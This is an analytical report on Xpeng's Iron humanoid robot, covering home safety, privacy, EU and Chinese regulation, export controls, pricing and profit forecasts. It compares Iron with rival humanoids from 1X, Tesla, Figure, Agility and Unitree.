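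| Self-check after a fall | Walking on with a damaged joint | Harm from the fall itself |
| Emergency stop by remote, button or app | Dangerous movement that somebody notices | Nobody is watching, or the stop itself makes the robot fall |
| Automatic braking | Walking into someone | A person who steps out too close to the robot |
| Contact-force limits and pinch protection | Squeezing or striking someone | The weight of a falling body |
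| Soft covering | Bruises from light contact | A heavy fall |
| Solid-state battery | Fire from a flammable liquid inside the cells | Short circuits and overheating |

Xpeng says that Iron can stop within a second at best. If it is walking at one metre per second and slows evenly over a full second, it travels another half a metre before it stops. That distance is short enough for an adult crossing a showroom, but not always for a toddler coming round a kitchen door.

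A robot can also hurt someone without falling. In a Shaanxi shopping mall, a dancing humanoid struck a child in the face and kept dancing, according to OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), an automatically written summary. A Unitree humanoid demonstrating martial arts at a museum in Hubei kicked a five-year-old girl in the face, and she lost four teeth, according to OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026). Neither robot was an Iron, and both were performing rather than doing housework, but a robot reaching into a cupboard also swings its arm at about the height of a child's head.

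Iron's contact-force limits could prevent this kind of accident if they work as Xpeng describes. Iron also keeps its grip during a collision, which would be useful when it is carrying a pan of soup but dangerous when it is holding a child's wrist, unless another safety function makes it let go.

The emergency stops work only if someone sees the danger in time, and at home the only person in the room may be a young child. It is also unclear whether Iron keeps balancing after an emergency stop or loses power at once. Xpeng would have to explain this to every household, because it affects when people should press the button.

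Xpeng puts each robot through more than 1,000 tests before it leaves the factory, and says it has tested key parts such as the legs and hands more than ten million times. If that means ten million bends of one knee, it equals about four and a half years of walking for two hours a day, at 50 bends a minute. Such testing is useful evidence of how parts wear, but little evidence of how often a whole robot falls over a toy or a dog.

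The rate of falls will matter even in a small pilot. Suppose 400 homes each use Iron for two hours a day, and it falls once in every 1,000 hours. The pilot would have about 290 falls a year. To limit that to one a month, Xpeng would need a robot that falls once in 24,000 hours. Xpeng could reduce the danger by avoiding homes with stairs or small children, and by having the robot work only when nobody else is in the room, but these conditions would exclude many of the families who most want help with the housework.

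### Cameras and memory in a private home

Iron's four cameras and nine microphones would record a great deal of family life. The robot also recognises and remembers people, which He Xiaopeng presented as a strength, saying "once it meets you, it remembers you". This gives returning customers a warmer welcome in a shop, but in a home Iron could build up a record of who lives there, who visits and when the house is empty.

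Xpeng made its main privacy promise in November 2025. It said its robots would follow the three laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction, plus a fourth law on privacy, Electrek reported. Under the fourth law, users' private data never leaves the robot, according to TechNode.

Iron's on-board computing makes the promise easier to keep, because the robot doesn't need to send every image to a data centre. It also has a dedicated security key, which can encrypt stored data so that a thief can't read it and can help the robot reject software from anyone but Xpeng. But the key doesn't control what the robot sends out, so Xpeng could still upload an encrypted video of somebody's kitchen.

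The promise is also hard to reconcile with Xpeng's plan to improve its models with data from working robots. A home robot can contribute only if something it has recorded or learned leaves the house. Xpeng could rely on robots in shops for training data, or ask households for permission to use theirs. It could also send only readings from the joints and fingers, or train part of the model on the robot and upload the resulting changes instead of the recordings. Xpeng hasn't said which it will choose, or whether it considers a video of an empty kitchen private.

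Remote help is harder to reconcile with Xpeng's promise that private data never leaves the robot. When Iron asks for support, a remote helper would usually have to look through its cameras to see what was wrong, as operators at some rival firms do. If Xpeng keeps the promise, the helper can't see the room, so the company may have to either weaken the promise or send a technician each time.

Several practical details are also unknown:

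- what Iron writes in its logs, and for how long it keeps them
- whether a guest can refuse to have their face remembered, or delete it afterwards
- whether Xpeng's staff can log in to a robot, and whether the owner would know
- whether an owner can refuse a software update and still use the robot

Outsiders could check part of the promise without Xpeng's help. Streaming video from four cameras at a modest 2 megabits per second each would send out 3.6 gigabytes an hour, which an owner would notice on a home router. But a compact description of a face is only a few kilobytes, so the robot could send it out unnoticed. To rule that out, Xpeng would have to let independent experts inspect the software.

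### Standards and product law

The most relevant international standard is ISO 13482 (2014), which covers personal care robots, including mobile servants. Makers who follow it must identify the hazards, design them out where possible, add protective measures for the rest and warn users about any that remain. ISO has been revising it to cover service robots more widely. Compliance is voluntary, though a regulator or insurer may want evidence of it.

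ISO has also been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that need active control to keep their balance. It was still a draft in 2025 and covers industrial workplaces, so even a finished version would not set rules for how a walking robot must behave around a crawling baby. Xpeng could still use its methods for stopping and falling.

China is still developing its own rules. Its industry ministry set up a standards committee for humanoid robots in late 2025, which published a framework in early 2026 listing the standards that experts need to write, with safety and ethics as one branch. On 30 November 2026 the science ministry added guidelines for "smart robots" that include the principles of putting humans first and keeping robots under control, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026). Neither document contains tests that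 a robot could pass or fail. China's certification scheme for robots is voluntary, so Xpeng could probably start a home pilot there without a special certificate.

The European Union is stricter. Its new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, the month Xpeng plans to begin production. To sell Iron in the EU, Xpeng will have to assess the robot's risks, document how it has dealt with them and attach a CE mark, the maker's declaration that the product meets EU law. Makers of most machines can do all this themselves, but an outside body has to examine a machine if its safety functions depend on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

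Iron may fall into that group. 凤凰网科技 reported that Xpeng trained the robot's walking on hundreds of millions of frames of human movement, so machine learning probably helps keep it upright. Xpeng could argue that a model which stops learning before it leaves the factory doesn't evolve by itself. That argument is weaker because Xpeng promotes Iron as a robot that keeps learning. Frequent updates would also give the examiners more to check.

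The regulation also affects privacy. Software-based safety systems must be able to record data about their safety decisions, and the maker has to ensure the records last for a year. The records could stay on the robot, but then an owner in Europe might not be able to wipe its memory completely.

Xpeng hasn't announced a certificate for home use. In its September release, it says Iron "meets high safety standards" but names no standard, and the long list of safety features from its AI Day doesn't include a certificate. A company about to sell a home robot would have good reason to advertise one, so Iron probably doesn't have one yet. This isn't alarming, because Iron will spend early 2027 in Xpeng's own shops.

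### China's export controls

From 29 December 2026, China will require licences to export some legged robots. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry is imposing the controls because, it says, the robots have military uses such as reconnaissance and bomb disposal. The ministry has promised to approve applications that meet the requirements.

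Announcement No. 63 (2026), the official text from the ministry and the customs administration, sets seven criteria for complete robots that walk on legs. Meeting any one of them is enough:

- a weight of at least 80 kg at the rated load with the battery, or 65 kg without it
- stable operation at 55°C or above, or at −30°C or below
- radio or satellite communication
- a top speed of at least 20 km/h
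- a range of at least 15 km
- a jump at least 60 cm long
- the ability to climb at least 30 cm

An explanatory note exempts robots with one or two legs, unless they can join together into a robot that the controls cover. Gao Junyao, a robotics researcher at the Beijing Institute of Technology, also said in 央广网's *部分腿式机器人为何启动出口管制？* (2026) that the controls apply to robots with four or more legs, not to humanoids. Some English coverage missed the exemption and treated weight as the main test. Iron would have been borderline under that test, since a rated load of 18 kg would bring it to exactly 80 kg.

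Gu Jie, an Xpeng vice-president (not Brian Gu), said on 2 December that the company had checked Iron against the new rules and that exports of complete robots would not be affected, 东方财富网 reported. The official text supports this. The paperwork could still cause delays, because exporters must declare the specifications of goods close to the limits, and customs can hold a shipment while it raises questions.

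Gu Jie's statement covers complete robots, but software may be a bigger problem. The announcement also controls operating systems, simulators, data-collection and training systems, and platforms linking robots to the cloud, if they are designed specially for legged robots. These controls apply to legged robots "of all types", defined as those with one or more legs. The exemption for two-legged robots appears only under complete robots. The controlled technology includes dexterous hands, movement control and task planning.

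Read literally, these rules could require Xpeng to get a licence before it sends some of its software or development tools to partners abroad. It is unclear whether they also cover the operating system inside an exported Iron, or an update that lets it fold towels. Xpeng intends to add most of the robot's skills after delivery, so if updates need a licence, a household in Munich could have a legal robot but wait months for the update that makes it useful.

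### Which homes the rules could delay

American homes are the least likely to get Iron by 2028. On 28 July 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) put foreign-made advanced robots, including humanoids, on a list of equipment that can't receive the authorisation needed for sale, according to *United States*, a notice from the Chinese state research institute CAICT. The law firm Han Kun (2026) explains in *准入式贸易管控* that a new model can enter the market only with conditional approval from the Department of War. A Chinese company is unlikely to get that approval for a walking robot with four cameras.

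Many Chinese makers are looking to Europe instead, an analyst at the research firm Omdia said in Humanoid.guide's *US bans new humanoid robot imports from foreign makers*. Xpeng plans to promote Iron there in the second half of 2027, which leaves just over a year to get it into European homes before Brian Gu's window ends in late November 2028. Xpeng could sell to museums and car dealers first and limit the robot's approved use to places with trained staff. A version for families would need a new risk assessment that covers children, stairs and pets, possibly an outside examination, and perhaps Chinese licences for its software. The launch in European homes could easily slip to 2029 or later.

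These rules are unlikely to keep Iron out of a few hundred carefully chosen Chinese homes by the end of 2028. A serious accident involving Iron or another company's humanoid could keep it out, because Chinese regulators could quickly make voluntary standards compulsory. Sales to ordinary Chinese families depend more on what happens when Iron falls. Xpeng would have to show that the robot can lose its balance or power next to a child without seriously hurting them, and soft skin and bent knees are unlikely to be enough.

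## Price and who would pay it

Xpeng has not set an exact price for Iron, but its leaders have given two rough estimates. On 26 November 2026, Brian Gu told Bloomberg Television that the robot might cost about as much as a mid-priced electric car, 凤凰网科技 reported. Xpeng's cars sell for 119,800 to 309,800 yuan, with a midpoint of about 215,000 yuan.

Within a week, He Xiaopeng gave a higher price of more than 300,000 yuan (about $45,000), roughly as much as Xpeng's high-end GX, and the profit margin could be around 50%, according to The Business Times' *Chinese EV maker Xpeng says robots could overtake cars in profits* (2026). The Business Times published his remarks on 1 December, and 凤凰网's *何小鹏接受外媒采访：5 年内小鹏人形机器人赚的钱，将超过汽车主业* (2026) identifies Bloomberg as the interviewer. Some Chinese reports wrongly date the remarks to 3 December.

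Gu's comparison was vague enough to fit both figures, and Lucia (2026) still used it on 2 December in *XPENG's IRON humanoid robot eyes 2027 sales at an EV-like price*. But 300,000 yuan, which He Xiaopeng gave as a minimum, is about 40% above the midpoint of Xpeng's range.

### What the 50% margin means

He Xiaopeng almost certainly meant gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the product but before research, marketing and administration. The interview doesn't specify which margin, but in the interview the robot's margin is almost four times that of the car business. Xpeng's cars had a gross margin of 13.1% in the third quarter, according to 证券时报's *小鹏人形机器人定价将超30万元* (2026), and 50% is 3.8 times that. Net margin wouldn't fit, because the company made a net loss.

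Leaving sales tax aside, a 300,000-yuan robot with a 50% gross margin would cost Xpeng 150,000 yuan to make.

He Xiaopeng has also said that a robot's hardware costs will at first be similar to a car's, but that software makes up half of a robot's total cost and only a tenth of a car's, 凤凰网财经 reported. The hardware comparison would hold only for a cheap car. At Xpeng's average margin, a 300,000-yuan car contains about 235,000 yuan of hardware, far more than Iron's whole budget. The cheapest Xpeng would contain about 94,000 yuan, which fits within that budget.

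Software's share of the cost per robot depends on how many robots Xpeng sells, because software is expensive to develop but almost free to copy. Suppose Xpeng keeps spending 3 billion yuan a year on Iron, as in 2026, and most of that goes on software. If it sells 20,000 robots a year, that is 150,000 yuan per robot, about half of the total cost. If it sells 100,000, the figure falls to 30,000 yuan, or a sixth. He Xiaopeng's estimate of "half" is therefore plausible for the early years. It is also compatible with a 50% gross margin, because gross margin normally excludes development spending.

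### Subscriptions

Buyers may have to keep paying after the purchase. 凤凰网科技 reported that Gu expects recurring revenue from software upgrades, robot training and the supporting data infrastructure. He did not say what the fees would be. Xpeng already plans to charge a subscription for its cars' advanced driver-assistance software from 2027, so a similar plan for Iron is plausible.

A flat fee of 1,000 yuan a month, for example, would add 60,000 yuan over five years, a fifth of the purchase price. Xpeng could instead charge by the token, the small unit of text or other data that AI companies often use to measure a model's work. A robot that talked to customers all day would then cost more to run than one that folded towels without talking. But Iron does most of its computing on board, so Xpeng has less reason to charge by usage than a company that pays for data-centre computing each time its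 robot processes a request.

Xpeng also hopes to earn money from robots it doesn't make. Gasgoo suggests Xpeng could take a share of the revenue when a German company sells a robot arm that uses Xpeng's WorldGPT model.

### Where 98% of the robots would go

He Xiaopeng said in the same interview that about 98% of the robots Xpeng plans to make would go to outside commercial partners. The Business Times contrasts this with use "within its own operations", and 凤凰网财经 does the same, so Xpeng would keep the remaining 2% or so for itself.

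Taken literally, the split leaves no robots for consumers. If the 2% were meant for households, they would get 400 of every 20,000 robots. A pilot in 400 homes is still a reasonable guess at what Xpeng might try, but the 98% figure doesn't imply one.

Xinhua reported in September that the first robots would go to Xpeng's stores and industrial parks, so the percentage can't apply to the first months of production. It probably covers a longer period, which He Xiaopeng didn't specify.

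Iron could still reach homes under this plan. Xpeng could lend families some of the robots it keeps, or a commercial partner, such as a housekeeping company, could buy Irons and place them with its customers. At 150,000 yuan each, 400 robots for lending would cost 60 million yuan to make, about 2% of what Xpeng is spending on Iron in 2026. The price is therefore no obstacle to a pilot, though it is a large obstacle to ordinary sales.

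### What an hour of Iron's work would cost

Spread over five years, the price of a 300,000-yuan robot comes to 60,000 yuan a year before subscriptions and repairs. A family that used it two hours a day would get 730 hours of work a year, at 82 yuan an hour. A shop that used it ten hours a day would get 3,650 hours, at 16 yuan an hour.

Iron will probably get less done in an hour than a person, so it is fairer to compare what each would cost to do the work a person does in an hour.

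| Iron's speed compared with a person's | Home, two hours a day | Shop, ten hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 82 yuan | 16 yuan |
| Half | 164 yuan | 33 yuan |
| A quarter | 329 yuan | 66 yuan |

Pay in China varies widely by city and job. Guangdong province set Guangzhou's minimum wage for hourly work at 23.7 yuan in March 2025. Suppose a cleaner there charges 50 yuan an hour and a shop assistant costs an employer 35 yuan an hour, including social insurance. These are round figures for illustration, not survey results.

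If Iron worked at half a person's speed, it would be slightly cheaper than the shop assistant but more than three times as expensive as the cleaner. To match the cleaner's rate, it would have to do more than six and a half hours of housework a day, and few homes have that much. For a family with two hours of housework a day, Iron would have to sell for about 91,000 yuan to match that rate, which is less than the cheapest Xpeng car and well below what Iron seems to cost to make.

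Upkeep and wear reduce the shop's advantage. If Iron worked at half human speed and repairs and software added 30,000 yuan a year, it would cost the shop 49 yuan to match an hour of a person's work, more than the assistant costs. A robot that works ten hours a day also wears out faster. Its knees could reach ten million bends, perhaps the limit of Xpeng's tests, after 11 months of walking ten hours a day. A showroom guide stands still for much of the day, so its knees should last longer, but five years is a generous assumption.

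Some buyers won't care about the hourly cost. A shop may buy Iron to attract customers, at least while humanoids are a novelty. A rich family may want one for its novelty too, or because they would rather not have a stranger in the house. An older person who needs help at unpredictable times might also value a robot that is there all day, even if it works for only two hours. But an ordinary family deciding between Iron and a cleaner would have little reason to choose Iron at this price, even if it could do the chores.

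### How many buyers there are

Humanoid makers shipped about 22,000 robots worldwide in the first half of 2026. Universities, research institutes and companies used to be the main customers, according to the Huxiu article *2万元的人形机器人，正走向iPhone时刻？* (易, 2026). Makers now also sell small humanoids for 10,000 to 30,000 yuan through online shops and shopping centres, but the first buyers are mostly developers, who want to program the robots, and schools, which use them to teach coding and AI.

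Ordinary households are much less interested. 易 watched two such robots, which start at 19,999 yuan, sing and dance in a Shenzhen shopping centre. Children gathered round them, but parents didn't think the performance was worth the money. An industry veteran told Huxiu that return rates for personal robots had long been high, and that some owners used theirs briefly, then left them in a corner.

Sales of these robots show that a low price isn't enough, but they don't show what families would pay for a robot that can do housework, because these robots can't. Iron will cost at least 15 times as much, so it will need to be far more useful. Families that stop using their robots are also unlikely to keep paying for upgrades, which would hurt Xpeng's subscription plans.

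Foreign demand may be larger. Morgan Stanley expects China to export 50,000 humanoids in 2026, Kitson reported. That forecast looks ambitious, because even if all 22,000 robots counted in the first half had been Chinese exports, China would have to export another 28,000 in the second. Xpeng can't rely on much of this demand in 2027, because its worldwide deliveries start only in the second half of that year and the US has closed its market to new foreign humanoids.

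In November 2025, Li Chao, a spokeswoman for China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country had more than 150 humanoid makers and warned against a flood of near-identical products. Iron's hands and in-house chips set it apart from most cheap humanoids, but a shop that wants a robot to greet customers may not need 21 degrees of freedom in each hand. If a much cheaper robot can do the greeting, Xpeng will struggle to charge 300,000 yuan for Iron.

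### Xpeng's profit forecasts

He Xiaopeng expects Iron to make good profits by January 2028, within a year of the start of mass production, according to 孙, who interviewed him at the Guangzhou Auto Show. He also believes its sales and profits over the next two years will exceed market expectations. In the Bloomberg interview, he predicted robots would earn Xpeng more than cars within three to five years, between late 2029 and late 2031.

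His reasons have as much to do with cars as with robots. China's car market is shrinking, and he expects the next one or two years to be hard for the industry. "We don't simply want scale. We need profits," he told Bloomberg. He thinks the robot business can grow faster because it faces fewer supply-chain and regulatory limits than car production. Kitson reported that Gu also sees a more straightforward path to profit in robots. The US ban makes the claim about regulation doubtful, and the supply of robot hands and precision gears may also limit growth.

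The first forecast depends on Gu's sales target. At a gross profit of 150,000 yuan per robot, Xpeng would need to sell 20,000 robots, the bottom of Gu's target range for 2027, to cover 3 billion yuan of annual spending on Iron. That would leave nothing for marketing or warranty repairs. Sales of 10,000 would cover only half of the spending. A good profit by January 2028 therefore requires sales well above 20,000, unless Xpeng cuts its spending or leaves development out of the calculation.

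The longer forecast is less demanding than it sounds. Xpeng's cars earned a gross profit of at most 3.2 billion yuan in the third quarter of 2026, or 12.7 billion a year at that rate. About 85,000 robots a year would match that profit. Xpeng expects to deliver nearly 50% more cars in the fourth quarter, which would raise the number of robots needed to about 120,000 if the margin stayed the same. Two or three production lines like the first could build that many running one shift each, so finding buyers would be harder than building the robots.

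Those buyers would also have to keep paying 300,000 yuan. If competition pushed the price down to 200,000 while Iron still cost 150,000 to make, the gross profit per robot would fall by two-thirds, and Xpeng would have to sell three times as many robots to earn the same amount. Households would need a much bigger price cut. To sell Iron for 91,000 yuan and keep a 50% margin, Xpeng would have to make it for about 46,000, less than a third of what it seems to cost now.

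## Rival makers' dates for home robots and what they have delivered

Families can already order Neo, a household humanoid from the Californian company 1X, for $20,000 or rent it for $499 a month. The purchase price is less than half of He Xiaopeng's minimum price for Iron, about $45,000. 1X offered Neo directly to households, whereas Xpeng plans to place Iron in shops for about a year before bringing it into homes.

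### Neo's first year on sale

In March 2025, 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, planned to test Neo in a few hundred homes by the end of that year. The company opened orders on 28 October 2025 and promised the first deliveries for 2026. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026) reports that customers booked 10,000 robots in five days, the company's whole production capacity for the following year. Each booking required only a refundable $200 deposit, 1% of the full price, so 10,000 bookings brought in about $2 million.

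By 30 April 2026, 1X had a factory running in Hayward, California, with more than 200 staff and an initial capacity of 10,000 Neos a year. At full capacity from that day, it could have built at most about 6,700 by the end of the year. The first robots went to employees for further development and testing in homes, and Børnich warned customers that some would have to wait beyond 2026.

Actual output was probably much lower at that point. 1X had made 17,000 motors since production began in Hayward. Each of Neo's hands has 22 degrees of freedom, and motors drive all of them. If each degree of freedom takes one motor and the 17,000 include hand motors, they would equip fewer than 400 pairs of hands, with none left for the arms and legs.

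In late October 2026, the Russian technology magazine Компьютерра (2026) reported in *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* that Neo was on sale but was still controlled by an operator in a virtual-reality headset. 1X has not disclosed how many customers have received a Neo. Neither 1X's promise nor Brian Gu's for Iron specified a number of households, so 1X could keep its promise with a handful of deliveries before 31 December.

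### What Neo's remote operators do

At the launch, 1X said Neo would open doors, fetch things and turn off the lights from the first day. If Neo doesn't know a chore, the owner can schedule a session with a 1X operator, according to The Robot Report. The operator wears a headset and steers the robot through the job, and Neo's AI model learns from the result. Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores* reports that owners choose the times and list the tasks they want done.

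Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal tried Neo before the launch, with an operator in control. The robot took about five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher. At that speed, the 20 items left by a family of four would take over half an hour. A human was already doing all the recognising and planning, so better AI planning alone would not have made the robot quick. The operator could see the items but not feel them, which is the problem Rodney Brooks describes. Neo has changed since that test, and 1X now builds touch sensors into its hands.

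Remote help is also expensive. If an operator earns $15 an hour and spends an hour a day on each robot, wages come to about $450 a month per robot, nearly all of Neo's monthly fee. If a customer bought the robot outright, the wages would use up the $20,000 price in less than four years. At that rate, 1X would need 1,250 operators working eight-hour shifts to support 10,000 robots.

The Robot Report is more optimistic about the business and argues that 1X could sell remote cleaning or care by subscription long before robots can work without operators. That could work if each operator needed only a few minutes per home, or if customers paid extra for the sessions. At the current fee, paying an operator for an hour a day leaves almost nothing to cover the robot.

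Owners can mark rooms that Neo must not enter, and the system can blur people's faces. Kyle Vogt, who co-founded the driverless-taxi company Cruise and is now building a home robot, thinks customers will accept some loss of privacy, as they did with Uber and Airbnb. The 10,000 bookings are weak evidence for his view, because 1X was open about its operators when it took them. But deposits are easy to cancel, and customers may feel differently once operators can see inside their homes.

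Xpeng has made no comparable offer of remote help in homes, and its privacy promise would make one awkward.

### Tesla's dates for Optimus

Tesla is the closest parallel to Xpeng. It also makes electric cars, it designs its own AI chips for both cars and robots, and it is building its Optimus humanoid where it used to build the Model S and Model X.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced the company's humanoid robot in August 2021 and said it could go on sale as early as 2023 (Fortune, 2022). In April 2024 he promised that it would be working in Tesla's factories by the end of the year and that deliveries to other companies would begin in 2025 (Fortune, 2024). By July he spoke of "low production" for Tesla's own use in 2025 and, "hopefully", high production for other companies in 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

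In January 2025, Elon Musk said Tesla had an internal plan to build roughly 10,000 Optimus robots that year, and he was confident that several thousand would be doing useful things by the end of it. A year later, he said Tesla's factories were not using Optimus "in a material way" (Electrek, *Musk admits no Optimus robots are doing ‘useful work’ at Tesla*, 2026).

Estimates of how many humanoid robots Tesla built in 2025 vary. Quartz's *Tesla's big bet on humanoid robots may be hitting a wall* (2025) reported that Tesla had made a few hundred nearly eight months into the year, and that by then its target was 5,000. Two people in the supply chain told Fast Company Middle East that Tesla had made close to 1,000 before it halted production. The higher figure is about a tenth of the original plan.

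Elon Musk told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026 that Tesla would be selling humanoid robots to the public by the end of 2027. Engadget reported the promise with open disbelief in *Elon Musk just told Davos that Tesla will sell humanoid robots* (2026).

| Date of statement | What Tesla or Musk promised | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | On sale as early as 2023 | Not yet on sale |
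| April 2024 | Working in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | No significant use by January 2026 |
| April 2024 | Deliveries to other companies in 2025 | Expected around the end of 2027 |
| July 2024 | High production in 2026 | Early production began in autumn 2026 |
| January 2025 | About 10,000 robots built in 2025 | Reports range from a few hundred to nearly 1,000 |
| January 2026 | Third version unveiled by the end of March 2026 | Postponed to the middle of 2026 |
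| January 2026 | Production starts before the end of 2026 | Kept |
| January 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Industrial customers first, homes later |

Tesla has kept one of these promises in full, its promise to start production. On 21 October 2026 it announced that the first production-quality Optimus robots had come off the line in Fremont, California. On the earnings call that followed, Musk warned investors not to expect large sales in 2027, according to *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* (易, 2026). Tesla didn't disclose any output, orders or revenue for the robot.

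He repeated the timetable at the shareholders' meeting on 3 December. 东方财富网 reported that he expects to have a "very useful" robot ready for large-scale production around the fourth quarter of 2027. Outside customers would get it from about the end of that year, starting with dangerous, repetitive or round-the-clock industrial work. 凤凰网科技 reported that homes would follow as output grows, but gave no date.

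The forecast wait for the first outside customer has therefore barely shortened in five years. It was at least 16 months in August 2021, eight to 20 months in April 2024, and about 14 months in October 2026. Gu's "one to two years" is similar, but Xpeng has given that forecast only once, so there is no later one to show whether its date is slipping too.

### Why Optimus is late

Tesla planned to build 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by December 2017 and reached that rate in the summer of 2018, about half a year late. Its Optimus robot is years behind the first dates Tesla gave, which suggests that the problems go well beyond setting up a production line.

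*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Musk listed Optimus's remaining problems as the AI, the electromechanical design and reliability. Asked where the design was still changing, a Tesla engineer named the hand and the robot's custom gears. Musk said the fingers have to be soft enough to handle delicate things but tough enough for constant use, and that they can't heal like skin. The hand both delays production and limits what the robot can do, because Tesla can't settle on a final production line while it is still redesigning the part the robot uses for most of its work.

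He also wants a robot that doesn't wear out after a month. If that means a month of non-stop work, or 720 hours, a family using the robot for two hours a day would take almost a year to reach it. A robot could therefore be durable enough for a home well before it was ready for a factory. Ability is a more serious obstacle to home use than durability.

Musk says Tesla cannot order Optimus's roughly 10,000 parts from existing suppliers, as a carmaker can with wheels or windscreens. The Fremont line should eventually make a million robots a year, but he expects reaching that rate to take at least another year.

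Optimus also lacks training data, because Tesla has no fleet of working robots to collect it. Tesla plans to fill this gap with the Optimus Academy, where 10,000 to 20,000 robots will practise tasks, about as many as Gu hopes to sell in all of 2027. Tesla will have to pay for these robots itself, whereas Xpeng hopes customers will pay for many of the robots that gather its data. Xpeng's approach is cheaper if it works, but shops will only buy robots that are already useful.

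Remote operation has made Tesla's progress hard to judge. In early 2024, Musk posted a video of Optimus folding laundry, and viewers noticed that a person just out of shot was controlling it. In December 2025, a robot that fell over at a demonstration appeared to lift its hands as if taking off a headset. *Tesla promotes Optimus as its next big breakthrough* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the doubts this raised about the robot's autonomy. In October 2026, Musk promised that within a month or two there would be a video of Optimus doing tasks that nobody had programmed in advance.

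Lambert thinks that Xpeng and Boston Dynamics, the American robot maker owned by Hyundai, are at least as far along as Tesla. In January, Electrek criticised Tesla for building the hardware before the software was ready. Xpeng intends to do the same from January 2027. It plans to start selling to outsiders six to 12 months after production begins, compared with about 14 months for Tesla.

### Makers that started with businesses

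The American company Agility Robotics makes the humanoid robot Digit for warehouses and has sold to businesses for longer than most of its rivals. In the first half of 2026 it sold no robots and had $174,362 in revenue, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). That is less than Xpeng would receive from selling four Irons.

Agility's prospects are better than you would expect from its revenue. Customers have committed to using its Digit robot at nine facilities, and the company has a $300 million order for 1,000 robots, which are due to start shipping in 2027. But that order comes from a single related party, and Agility's best-known customer has only three robots. The order works out at $300,000 per robot, nearly seven times the minimum price of an Iron, though that may include software and support.

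Brett Adcock, the founder of the American company Figure, said in February 2025 that home trials of its robots would begin that year. In October 2025 the company presented the Figure 03, which it designed with homes in mind, but gave no price or date for household sales. Figure put the initial capacity of its factory at 12,000 robots a year.

Figure's best-documented work is in a car plant. The company reported in November 2025 that an earlier model had spent 11 months loading metal parts at BMW's factory in South Carolina and had contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Xpeng's factory trial, with the screws, was much less successful. By spring 2026, Figure had doubled its output and deliveries three months in a row, according to eWeek's *1X Opens US Factory, Targets 10,000 Humanoid Robots in First Year*. That is an eightfold increase, but it could be from five robots to 40 or from 500 to 4,000.

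Hyundai is the other carmaker with a dated plan. Electrek reported that Boston Dynamics was due to send its Atlas humanoid to Hyundai's factories in 2026, and that Hyundai plans a plant that can build 30,000 robots a year. At the CES technology show in January 2026, Hyundai said that Atlas would start sorting parts in 2028 and move on to assembling components by 2030. Hyundai therefore allowed about two years for Atlas to learn a narrow job in the company's own buildings, while Gu allows at most two years for Iron to move from showrooms into homes.

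### Unitree and UBTech

Unitree has delivered far more humanoids than any of the American companies. It says it delivered more than 5,500 in 2025, about two-fifths of the roughly 13,000 that eWeek reports for the whole industry. Few of them do housework. The buyers are mainly researchers, developers and schools, as with the cheap humanoids in Chinese shopping centres.

This kind of demand explains how the industry can sell thousands of robots that aren't yet very useful. Alex Zhou, founder of the robot-hand maker LinkerBot, estimates that companies installed about 20,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 but that at most a few thousand are actually working, according to Nexithon Technologies. Customers bought most of the others for entertainment. Zhou's total is higher than eWeek's, but the working robots are a minority of either.

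Unitree's full-size H2 costs $29,900, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of coverage by the newsletter The Rundown Robotics. It is 180 cm tall, weighs 70 kg and has 31 degrees of freedom, not counting its fingers. Iron has 34 without its hands, so the two robots' bodies are similarly complex. Most of what Xpeng can offer for the extra $15,000 is in the hands, skin and software.

In October 2026 Unitree also released a video of a new version, the H2-X, fighting off an intruder and lifting a car off a trapped person. Unitree gave no price or delivery date, and the video doesn't show whether a person was controlling the robot. Unitree has not set a date for selling a robot to families, and Wang Xingxing's forecast covers only when robots will become generally useful.

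In May 2025, UBTech, a Shenzhen company, planned to launch a $20,000 humanoid companion for the home that year. Its large orders came from industry instead, and the company said they totaled more than 1.1 billion yuan for the year by late November.

### The robots side by side

The table also includes Voxel, a two-legged home robot from the New York start-up Tuesday Labs. The company has copied 1X's deposit and price but expects to deliver in 2028 or later. *Media Monitor* reports that the robot still needs a major hardware redesign.

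| Robot | First date for homes | Latest date for homes | Price | Delivered to customers | Households served | Remote operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xpeng Iron | Around 2030 (March 2025) | Late 2027 to late 2028 (Gu) | Over 300,000 yuan, about $45,000 (company) | None | None | Not disclosed for homes |
| 1X Neo | Tests in a few hundred homes in 2025 | First deliveries in 2026 | $20,000, or $499 a month (company) | Not disclosed; 10,000 booked (company) | Not disclosed | An operator for chores it doesn't know |
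| Tesla Optimus | End of 2027 | After industrial customers, no date | $20,000 (company target, 2024) | None | None | Seen in demonstrations |
| Figure 03 | Trials in 2025 | No sale date at its launch in October 2025 | Not given at its launch | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Tuesday Labs Voxel | 2028 or later | 2028 or later | $20,000 (company projection) | None | None | Not disclosed |
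| Unitree H2 | None | None | $29,900 (list price) | Over 5,500 humanoids of all models in 2025 (company) | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

Tesla's $20,000 price for Optimus looks out of date. Electrek reported that Musk gave that figure in June 2024, along with a production cost of about $10,000. He now says the cost of making Optimus is approaching that of the Cybercab, Tesla's driverless taxi, which he planned to sell for under $30,000. The Cybercab is a two-seat car and is unlikely to cost as little as $10,000 to make.

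It isn't clear whether robot makers do better by starting with homes or with businesses. 1X found thousands of interested families within a week, but a year later its Neo robot still depended on operators. Agility found serious business customers but has earned very little from them so far. Unitree has done best on deliveries by selling to people who don't need the robot to do a job. Xpeng's plan to start with showroom guides is sensible because they also do little practical work, but good sales in that market would be weaker evidence of Iron's usefulness than good sales to factories.

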